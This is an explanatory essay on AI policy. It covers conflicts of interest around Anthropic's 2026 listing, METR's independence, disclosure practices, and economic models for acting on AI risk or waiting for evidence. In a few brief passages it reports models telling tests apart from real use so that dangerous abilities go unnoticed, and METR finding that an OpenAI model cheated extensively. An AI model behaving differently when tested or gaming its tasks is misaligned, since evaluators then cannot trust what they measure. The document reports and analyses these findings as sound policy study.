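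Most of these people have incentives in both directions, so knowing that someone has a stake doesn't show which way it biases them. People who reassure the public have stakes too. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Jensen Huang, who complains of excessive alarm about AI, heads Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

A speaker's stake can also be professional or social. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, argues that journals are far more likely to publish an article that criticises the technology than one that praises it. Academics also have to redesign their courses because students hand in AI-generated essays, and cheap machine intelligence could lower their social status.

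### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, almost ten weeks after its head, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. News reports give different figures for the listing, but most can be reconciled.

- **Shares sold.** WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each and that its seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives 980 million for the company alone, a figure that appears to include the founders' shares.
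- **Money raised.** The public sale brought in about $81 billion. Private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia added $26 billion, which gives the widely reported total of $107 billion. About $2 billion of that went to the founders.
- **Value of the company.** The shares closed at $97.17. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at that price at $1.3 trillion, counting only existing shares, or $1.8 trillion if the count includes shares it may still have to issue. The value passed $2 trillion only briefly during the day.

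Reuters calculated that Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. They sold only a little over 1% of their holding in the listing. A 10% change in the share price therefore changes their combined wealth by about $15 billion.

Anthropic was planning to list its shares before Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported in December that the company had hired a law firm to prepare. Readers of Amodei's call needed to know that he might soon be selling shares to the public.

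The share price doesn't show whether his warning helped, because nobody could separate the effect of one essay from the effects of other events. Prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, but cut their estimates after a briefing on its finances and again after technology shares fell in November. The shares then sold for more than the planned $70 to $78. Anthropic's prospectus also warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, but companies have to tell investors about serious risks, so that warning is weak evidence of motives.

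### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators or rules to serve its own interests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. He said the company was undermining start-ups with exaggerated warnings.

The 2025 dispute was mainly about SB 53, a Californian law that requires more transparency from AI companies and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it openly. Amodei answered the charge that SB 53 would crush start-ups by saying that the law affects only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good answer, but the law could still give Anthropic an advantage over large rivals, because a company that already does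 what a law requires pays less to comply than one that doesn't.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that the leading companies slow down together and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, he wanted the US government to mediate, or at least enable, the discussions. Sam Altman agreed.

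In a post on 13 September, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length. He argued that the two companies are the frontier, so they can slow down without anybody's permission. He accused them of wanting to form a cartel, replace product liability with a regulatory approval process, and send friendly evaluators to police their competitors. He added that slowing down would be good business, since customers want predictable products and a damaging cyberattack could lead to huge lawsuits.

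This advice has a gap. Sacks tells the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but he objects to suspending antitrust law for them. An agreement between two dominant competitors about what to build could break that law. If only one of them slows down, it may lose customers to the other.

A column by Erick Erickson in Townhall makes a more specific case for capture, on the grounds that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a start-up can't. As an invented example, a yearly audit costing $20 million would take about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue, at the rate it earned in the first half of 2026, and 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Exempting small companies would remove most of this advantage. The charge of capture is therefore easier to judge from a proposed law's text than from its supporters' character.

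Erickson says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, so its details need checking. The column dates Sacks's reply to a Friday, for example, but he posted it on a Sunday.

Other critics suspect the companies of trying to avoid regulation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, pointed out that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that centre. They preferred to choose their own evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, thinks the talk of caution diverts political will that could have achieved something. Sacks suspects the companies of seeking regulation, while Kokotajlo fears their talk is a way of heading it off. Either could be explained by a wish for profit, so knowing that a company wants to make money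 doesn't tell us which of them is right.

Both companies defended themselves in the same report. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Pausing is better evidence of sincerity than calling for regulation because it costs money, although a company might also pause to win back customers after an embarrassing incident.

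### Did the concern come before the companies?

Alexander rejects the idea that warnings about AI are a corporate plot. He first argues that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, and says most of the researchers surveyed were academics with no company affiliation. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning.

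This is good evidence that the concern doesn't depend on owning shares in Anthropic, but people called "unaffiliated" can still have ties to the industry. Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and left so that he could speak about the danger. Academics also work closely with companies. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language technology and found that 28% had at least one author from industry, while fewer than 3% had only industry authors. In 2024, more than a third had an industry author. Alexander also has a stake in the argument, because he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, one of the former employees he cites.

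His second argument is that company leaders were worried before they ran companies. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he hoped the organisations building AI could be persuaded to cooperate on safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

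These records make it very unlikely that Amodei invented his concern to sell shares in 2026. They show that he supported something like his present proposal nine years earlier. But someone who has sincerely worried about AI since 2013 may still prefer, without noticing it, safety rules that suit his company or timing that suits its stock market listing. So although Alexander refutes the claim that the concern is fake, readers still have to examine the particular policy.

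### How much a motive should count

A speaker's motive doesn't refute their claim. A fire alarm seller who says your kitchen is on fire may well be right. But if you can't see the kitchen, the seller's motive affects how much you can learn from the warning.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. The percentages below are invented.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Listener's estimate after the warning |
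|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who gains from it | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Someone with no stake | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Someone who loses by it | 30% | 5% | 72% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. In the first row, it is 0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8). The listener learns very little from the first warning, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. The same arithmetic applies to reassurance from an executive whose company would profit from it.

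The table applies when the listener has only the speaker's word. If the speaker publishes data and a method that rivals can check, the quality of the data matters far more than the speaker's motive.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, belongs mostly in the third row. He resigned on 8 September 2026 because he thought the industry was "gambling with our lives", and Alexander says Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. Similarly, Kokotajlo refused in 2024 to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million.

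Erickson argues in a column that Coxon wasn't independent. The column reports that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months, and that in 2022 he took a scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. It also reports that the first three accounts to promote Coxon's post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund directed by another Anthropic investor.

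Coxon's short tenure limits how much he could have seen inside the company. It may also mean that he gave up shares he would have received later, not shares he already owned. The scholarship is weak evidence of anything, since he received it four years earlier and then resigned from the company the donor had invested in. The fact that other people shared his post is evidence of their interests, not his.

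Giving up a fortune shows that someone is sincere, but they can still be wrong. Coxon's resignation is a reason to take his account of what he saw seriously. It gives much less support to his forecast of what AI will do to humanity, because the forecast depends on arguments that outsiders can assess.

### Is METR independent?

Many claims in this field rely on METR's measurements, and Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside AI companies. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". This charge involves three kinds of ties.

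Speakers may have personal ties to AI companies. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), METR grew out of a research centre run by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and its head, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. He argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants.

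METR relies on donations and raised $71 million in six months. It says that it accepts nothing from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees. The writer Kevin Bass claimed that Anthropic shares support it indirectly, because Moskovitz's shares help to fund Good Ventures and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the claim but did not verify it. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving said that his organisation did not receive them. Moskovitz's reply addresses personal enrichment, but a foundation that owns shares has more to give away when their value rises. Bass's account, if correct, would show that a donor has a possible conflict of interest, but not that the donor influenced METR's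 findings.

The third tie is access. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR takes no payment for assessing risks but that companies give it access to their models and free use of them. This dependence seems more serious than the donors' shares, because a company that dislikes an assessment can make the next one harder. Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

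Anthropic has since set terms that deal with some of these problems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have office space and internal access at the company. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, although it can redact some information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic also expects evaluators to be independent, for example by owning no shares in the company and taking no funding from it.

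METR has published findings that were probably unwelcome to companies, including that an OpenAI model cheated extensively and that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence. METR also promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Readers can reasonably treat it as a careful evaluator with close ties to the industry. A regulator with a legal right of access would provide a check that METR can't.

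### Undisclosed ties on the other side

People who ask governments to wait for better evidence also have something to gain or lose. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which called for strong evidence before governments adopt the most demanding rules. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies and that the article did not disclose these ties. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. Future AI rules might affect all of these companies.

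In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and were expressing personal views. The note still didn't name the companies, so readers couldn't tell from it whether a proposed rule would affect an author's start-up.

Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests a motive that the omission alone doesn't prove. They counted no such tie for twelve of the seventeen authors, and the argument for strong evidence may be right whoever makes it. But the authors were giving political advice, and a policymaker could easily have taken them all for disinterested academics.

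### How common undisclosed ties are

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI policy as a whole, but research on social media offers a comparison. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records to see whether their authors had recently worked for, received money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

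They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% mentioned any link to industry. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that fell within the journal's own time limits for disclosure. Editors with industry ties handled about a third of the articles that had academic editors, and no published article disclosed these editors' ties.

The count includes ties that some researchers would not consider conflicts, such as having written a paper with a Microsoft employee when the new article is about Facebook. It probably also misses ties, because when Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors.

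A funding tie can matter even if the researcher is completely honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers who already hold views it likes and doesn't interfere with their work. The money helps them publish more and win promotion, so their views spread without anyone changing their mind. Donors who worry about AI could have the same effect on safety research. Readers therefore need to know who funds a researcher, even if the funder has never told the researcher what to write.

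### Advocates and honest brokers

Speakers should also disclose which role they are playing. The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes an issue advocate, who argues for a particular policy, from an honest broker, who sets out a range of policies and the evidence on each. Both roles are legitimate, but problems arise when an advocate poses as a broker.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these roles to interpret 2,664 comments about AI from people and organisations to US agencies. For comments of the same length, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses act as advocates and civil society organisations as honest brokers.

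The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a campaign group can cite fifty sources that all favour the same policy, and the study did not record which policies the comments supported. Its results on self-citation are more useful. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of the cases in which commenters cited their own organisation's work. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups. A reader therefore learns more from checking whose evidence an organisation cites than from knowing what sort of organisation it is.

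### When disclosure backfires

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate and others if it was high. Advisers who earned more from high guesses exaggerated more when they had to disclose this. The participants discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to offset the exaggeration.

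Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had warned their listeners. They may also have expected listeners to discount the advice and raised their figures to compensate. Suppose an adviser knows the jar holds $20. Without disclosure, he says $24 and the listener subtracts $2. With disclosure, he says $29 and the listener subtracts $4. The listener is more suspicious after the disclosure, but her guess is less accurate, at $25 instead of $22.

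This experiment differs from public debate because the advisers were dealing with strangers, had no reputation to protect, and faced no rival adviser who could contradict them. When an executive discloses a stake in public, journalists and competitors can examine his claims more closely. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat disclosure as a substitute for evidence.

Opponents can also use disclosures to harass people. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* discusses an open letter from more than 150 signatories asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose ties to the AI industry. The paper supports the main request but warns that colleagues may use the information to punish philosophers who work with companies. It also argues that the letter goes too far in asking about close personal relationships with company employees. Campaigners for regulation also have reason to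 worry, since The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure supporters of SB 53.

Some limits would reduce this danger. Speakers can give the size of a holding as a range and describe a relationship without naming the other person. An organisation can deal with a relationship privately by giving the work to somebody else. The AI newsletter Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly. Critics should explain how a stake could have distorted a particular claim, because if they can't, they are only attacking the speaker.

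### Removing the stake

Removing a stake is often better than disclosing it. Many AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, including the people who judge whether a new model is safe to release. Suppose one of these evaluators owns $2 million in shares, and reporting a serious danger would delay a model and lower the share price by 20%. She would lose $400,000 by reporting it. If the company paid her the same total in cash, she would lose nothing directly.

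One objection to paying evaluators in cash instead of shares is that an alarm is a stronger signal when everyone can see that raising it costs the evaluator money. That is true, but nobody hears about the alarms that evaluators with shares decide not to raise. Another objection is that colleagues may trust an evaluator less if she doesn't own shares as they do. Even when she is paid in cash, an evaluator who annoys her managers can still lose her job, so she also needs protection from dismissal and a way to report to somebody outside the company.

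Anthropic already expects outside evaluators to own none of its shares, and it could apply the same rule to the employees who assess its risks. Cost is a weaker objection to this than it used to be. A young company may pay in shares because it has little cash, but Anthropic has just raised more than $100 billion.

Some stakes can't be removed, such as a campaigner's reputation or a founder's attachment to his company, and a rule that excluded everyone with a stake would exclude most people who understand the technology. Speakers therefore need to disclose the stakes they still have.

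### A model disclosure statement

A useful statement names the policy, explains how the speaker could gain or lose from it, and identifies any evidence that readers have to take on trust. This one is for an invented supporter of a safety law:

> I am writing as an advocate for a law that would require outside tests of the most capable AI models before release. I worked for Company A until March 2026 and still own between $1 million and $5 million of its shares. The law could help Company A by burdening its smaller rivals, or hurt it by delaying its next model. I have not signed any agreement that limits what I can say about the company. I now work for a nonprofit that gets about 60% of its income from Foundation B, which also owns shares in AI companies. The foundation did not see this article before publication. A close relative works for a company that the law would cover. I have warned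 about AI for six years and would be embarrassed if the danger turned out to be small. One of my claims, in the fourth paragraph, relies on a test result that I am not allowed to publish, so it deserves less weight than the others.

An invented opponent of the same law could use the same form:

> I oppose this law, and I am writing as an advocate. My investment fund owns shares in three AI companies, C, D and E. My share of those holdings is worth between $5 million and $10 million. Testing would cost each company money and could delay its products. Company D paid for the study of testing costs that I cite, and I have not seen its data. I have argued against AI regulation since 2023, and a serious accident would damage my reputation.

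## Weighing action now against waiting for evidence

Governments often have to decide what to do about an AI danger before anyone can show whether it is real. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to serious damage.

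Waiting doesn't guarantee that the evidence will arrive. Companies keep important information to themselves, and tests before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. They judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to escape human control in a way that people had no clear means of reversing. The attack on Hugging Face five months later fell far short of that, so the judgement may still have been right, but the attack shows how quickly the relevant evidence can change.

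Several companies faced this dilemma in 2025 and released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The trial with 153 novices did not settle whether those models needed the safeguards, but a company can relax them later much more easily than anyone can reverse the harm from an epidemic.

Waiting for evidence carries risk, as any other choice does, though people sometimes treat it as neutral. If the harm is real, it continues during the wait, as it did for decades with tobacco and fossil fuels.

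### A worked decision

Suppose an AI product has a 10% chance of causing a serious harm that would cost society $100 million. A safeguard costs $4 million and removes 80% of the loss. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others.

If the government never acts, the expected cost is 0.1 × 100, or 10. If it acts now, it pays 4 whatever happens and still has a 10% chance of suffering the remaining loss of 20, so the expected cost is 4 + 0.1 × 20, or 6.

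The government could also wait for a signal that shows for certain whether the harm is real. Let h be the share of the harm exposure that passes before the safeguard is in place. If the harm is real, the government pays 4 for the safeguard, suffers the full loss during the unprotected share (100h), and suffers a fifth of the loss during the rest (20 × (1 − h)). These add up to 24 + 80h. If the harm isn't real, it pays nothing. The expected cost is therefore

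0.1 × (24 + 80h) = 2.4 + 8h

Waiting beats acting now if 2.4 + 8h is less than 6, which means that h must be below 0.45.

Real signals are less reliable. Suppose the signal misses a real harm half the time but never gives a false alarm. There is then a 5% chance that the harm is real and the government finds out, and a 5% chance that the harm is real and the government suffers all of it. The expected cost is

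0.05 × (24 + 80h) + 0.05 × 100 = 6.2 + 4h

This is always more than 6, so acting now is better even if the safeguard could take effect the moment the signal arrived.

If nobody can undo the safeguard, and it gives up benefits worth 5 when the harm isn't real, the expected loss from acting now is 4 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5, which is worse than doing nothing.

| Policy | Expected cost | If h = 0.3 | If h = 0.6 |
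|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Act now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait for a perfect signal | 2.4 + 8h | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Wait for a signal that misses half of real harms | 6.2 + 4h | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Act now with a safeguard that nobody can undo | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The value of h depends partly on how well the government has prepared. Suppose the exposure is spread evenly over ten years and proof takes two years. If a law takes three more years, h is 0.5 and waiting for the perfect signal costs 6.4. If officials have drafted the law in advance and can bring it into force one year after the proof, h is 0.3 and waiting costs 4.8. Preparation that costs less than 1.2 would therefore make waiting better than acting now.

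Acting now is better than never acting if the chance of harm is above 5%, because the safeguard costs 4 and saves 80 if the harm is real. When h is 0.3, acting now is better than waiting for a perfect signal only if the chance of harm is above about 14%.

### When a choice cannot be undone

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher compared preserving a natural area with developing it. People who preserve a canyon this year can still build a dam there later, but flooding it is irreversible. If they expect to learn more about what the canyon is worth, preserving it has additional value because they can act on what they learn. Economists call this quasi-option value. Even a decision-maker who cares only about the average result should count it.

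In the worked example, a government that expected to learn nothing would compare a cost of 10.5 for adopting the irreversible safeguard with a cost of 10 for doing nothing, and would do nothing. If it expects a perfect signal and h is 0.3, keeping the decision open reduces the cost from 10 to 4.8. The quasi-option value is the difference, 5.2.

Arrow and Fisher's argument can support either side of a dispute about AI, depending on which choice is harder to reverse. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can't recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer who waits six months to publish the parameters can still publish them afterwards, so quasi-option value favours waiting.

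Rules can also be hard to undo. A temporary ban may become permanent because officials, companies and campaigners come to depend on it. The loss of benefits is sometimes irreversible too. If a rule delays an AI-designed medicine by two years, repealing the rule doesn't help the patients who died without the medicine in that time.

A government can reduce this problem by making its rule easy to repeal. Suppose the rule in the example forfeits benefits only until officials learn that the harm isn't real and repeal the rule, which takes a share r of the period. Acting now then costs 6 + 4.5r. If r is one half, the cost is 8.25, which is still less than the 10 for doing nothing. An expiry date helps only if lawmakers are prepared to let the rule expire.

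Waiting has no quasi-option value if nobody will learn anything in the meantime. A government that waits five years without funding research or collecting reports has mostly just delayed its decision.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have modeled how quickly society should adopt AI while still learning about its dangers. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but might cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, the sectors that have switched suffer damage, and some of them can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster could do the least damage.

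Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper gives an example in which a new technology has an initial 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and the damage in each sector using the technology is one to five times that sector's output. Half of those sectors can't switch back to the old technology. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, society should take about 40 years to adopt it everywhere. If it grows 1.8 points faster, adoption should take almost 60 years.

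Under their formula, with the smaller growth advantage, no sector should adopt the technology for about 18 years, but 29% of sectors should be using it after 30 years. With the larger advantage, the first sectors should adopt it after about nine years, but only 14% should be using it after 30. By then the estimated chance of disaster has fallen from 20% to about 5%.

The model gives the surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that, in the model, damage grows with the technology's power, so disinformation from a more capable AI does more harm. Another is that when output will grow very fast for a long time, a short delay gives up only a small part of the total benefit, while a disaster could spoil much of it.

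These dates are not a timetable for AI, because the right values are hugely uncertain, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. They chose the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The example also assumes that both technologies are equally good at the start. If the new technology started out more than 25% more productive, the safest sectors would adopt it immediately under the formula.

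In the model, companies would adopt the technology faster than is best for society because they don't bear all the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector, but it would need very detailed information. It could instead let companies in low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and keep it out of high-risk sectors until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox and prove that some version of it is better than leaving companies alone.

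The model's most questionable assumption is that people learn about the danger equally fast whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans considers what happens if people discover harms only by using AI. Slower adoption then delays discovery, so faster adoption is generally better, particularly if users can stop later. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the work, bases the case for a pause on what people could learn during it. If they can't learn anything then, a pause makes sense only for someone who is very worried.

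Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Researchers can test whether a model helps novices grow a virus without releasing it to the public, as they did in the trial of 153 people. They can't learn in a laboratory what ten years of AI tutoring does to schoolchildren, but introducing it gradually would let them compare schools that use it with schools that don't. The case for delay is therefore stronger for dangers that people can study before release.

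Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by use and learning by waiting in one model. A company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about the harm or gains more from success than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator can raise over time depending on what it has learned. As an invented example, a regulator might let a company expand its diagnostic AI from 10 hospitals to 50 next year, and then to 200 if the patients in those 50 do well.

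The cap works because the company is more eager than society to move fast. If the company chooses to go slower than the cap allows, it probably has a reason that society would share, such as bad news from its own tests. If it has only good news, the cap keeps it from going faster than the regulator would have gone based on the regulator's own information. Among policies with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

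In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard limit on experimentation, which they likened to the regulatory sandboxes that some governments use for financial technology and AI. Their newer model has only one company and assumes the regulator can measure how far the technology has spread and stop it from spreading further. In practice, companies compete across borders, and nobody can enforce a limit on how fast an AI model spreads once people have downloaded it.

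Companies that use AI face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares full deployment, a small trial and waiting. The trial is better than waiting when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the trial's cost. Rapid progress can give a company reason to postpone full deployment, because a system installed today may capture only part of next year's improvement. Tewari, a technology investor, models a company's profits and leaves out harm to other people, but a government could use the same reasoning to test a rule in one region or sector before applying it everywhere.

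### Bostrom on the cost of delay

Nick Bostrom thinks that people who want to delay superintelligence overlook those who will die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he notes that 170,000 people die every day, and expects that a superintelligence under human control could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building one to having risky surgery for a heart condition that would otherwise be fatal. In this paper he counts only the interests of people already alive.

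His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The calculation ignores how people feel about gambling their remaining years on a small chance of a very long life, so it doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable.

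The threshold also depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it were only 60 years, the threshold would be 33%. If it were 1,400 years but people valued each future year 3% less than the one before, the threshold would be about 44%, because most of those years are centuries away.

Bostrom then asks how long people should wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the higher chance of a successful launch more than makes up for the deaths during that year. Suppose the risk is 20% now and would be 19% next year. Suppose also that people have an average of 40 years left and die at a constant rate, so 2.5% die each year. Someone alive today has an 80% chance of surviving a launch now, but only a 79% chance (0.975 × 0.81) of living another year and surviving a launch then. On these figures,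 people should launch now.

But 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving a year and then the launch is 80.4%, so people should wait. The constant death rate in Bostrom's model overstates the deaths during a delay of a year or two by a factor of about three.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. During the pause, safety researchers could examine the actual system, and he expects them to make rapid progress at first. He also models safety tests that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. With these tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing, rather than to set a fixed date.

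Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, rejects this in *Full speed ahead*. He describes the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general case for speed, although the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he wasn't claiming the view he examined was correct, and that it could be one part of a more plausible view. When introducing the paper in that post, he also advised readers not to fixate on the numbers.

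The largest omission is future generations. If they count, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive today, and a delay would not take away future generations' chance to benefit. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom himself argued that even very long delays could be best for this reason if they reduced existential risk. People alive today also have different interests. Someone who is dying might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse, but a launch would expose both to the same risk.

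Whatever the ideal date for a pause, trying to impose one could make things worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. Development might move to less careful companies or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast when it ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. He offers these as possibilities, without evidence of how likely they are, so they are better reasons to design a pause carefully than to reject one.

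### Waiting and reacting quickly

The strongest argument for waiting includes a plan for what to do when evidence arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor propose making society more resilient to AI's dangers by taking steps now that will help people deal with unexpected developments later. Their measures include better tools for finding and fixing software flaws, stronger defences in places such as email systems and DNA suppliers, more technical expertise in government, and protection for whistleblowers. Most of these would be useful even if AI never became much more dangerous than it is today.

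They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences or limits on open models. They argue that such limits would become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper to build, and would concentrate power in a few companies, so that a failure at any of them could affect everybody. They doubt that governments can simply compromise between people who fear superintelligence and people who don't, because a restriction meant to prevent one danger could increase another.

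Suppose resilience measures halve the possible loss in the worked example from 100 to 50. Never adopting the safeguard then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 50, or 5, and adopting it now has an expected cost of 4 + 0.1 × 10, also 5. If the resilience measures cost less than 1, they are better than adopting the original safeguard alone, which had an expected cost of 6. They may also protect against dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

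Reacting quickly works less well when the harm arrives all at once. In the example h is then 1, and waiting for even a perfect signal costs 10.4, slightly more than never acting, because the government buys the safeguard after the damage is done. Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with the *AI 2027* team therefore affects policy as well as forecasts. Governments will have time to learn if dangerous AI spreads through many small, visible failures, but they may get no useful warning if AI systems become much more capable within a few months inside one company.

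Resilience can also take a long time to build. Governments can't train thousands of security specialists or replace old hospital software after an attack begins. Bengio and colleagues expect other safeguards to fail in some cases, so they include resilience as one of several layers of protection. A government could combine resilience with limits on the few uses where a failure would be sudden and irreversible, though Narayanan and Kapoor would object to general limits on who may develop or use AI.

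Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which results would make governments reconsider their plans. Their examples include an AI system that completes several-week software projects on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. They would match the timing of each policy to the relevant evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do and whether existing defences still work, while changes to employment policy can wait for observed effects on jobs.

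A chosen result is useful only if someone can measure it. METR's standard tasks, for example, are too short to show whether a model can do several weeks of work. A government that waited for those tasks to show this would be relying on a test that often misses the capability, which in the worked example is worse than acting now.

### How often precaution was a mistake

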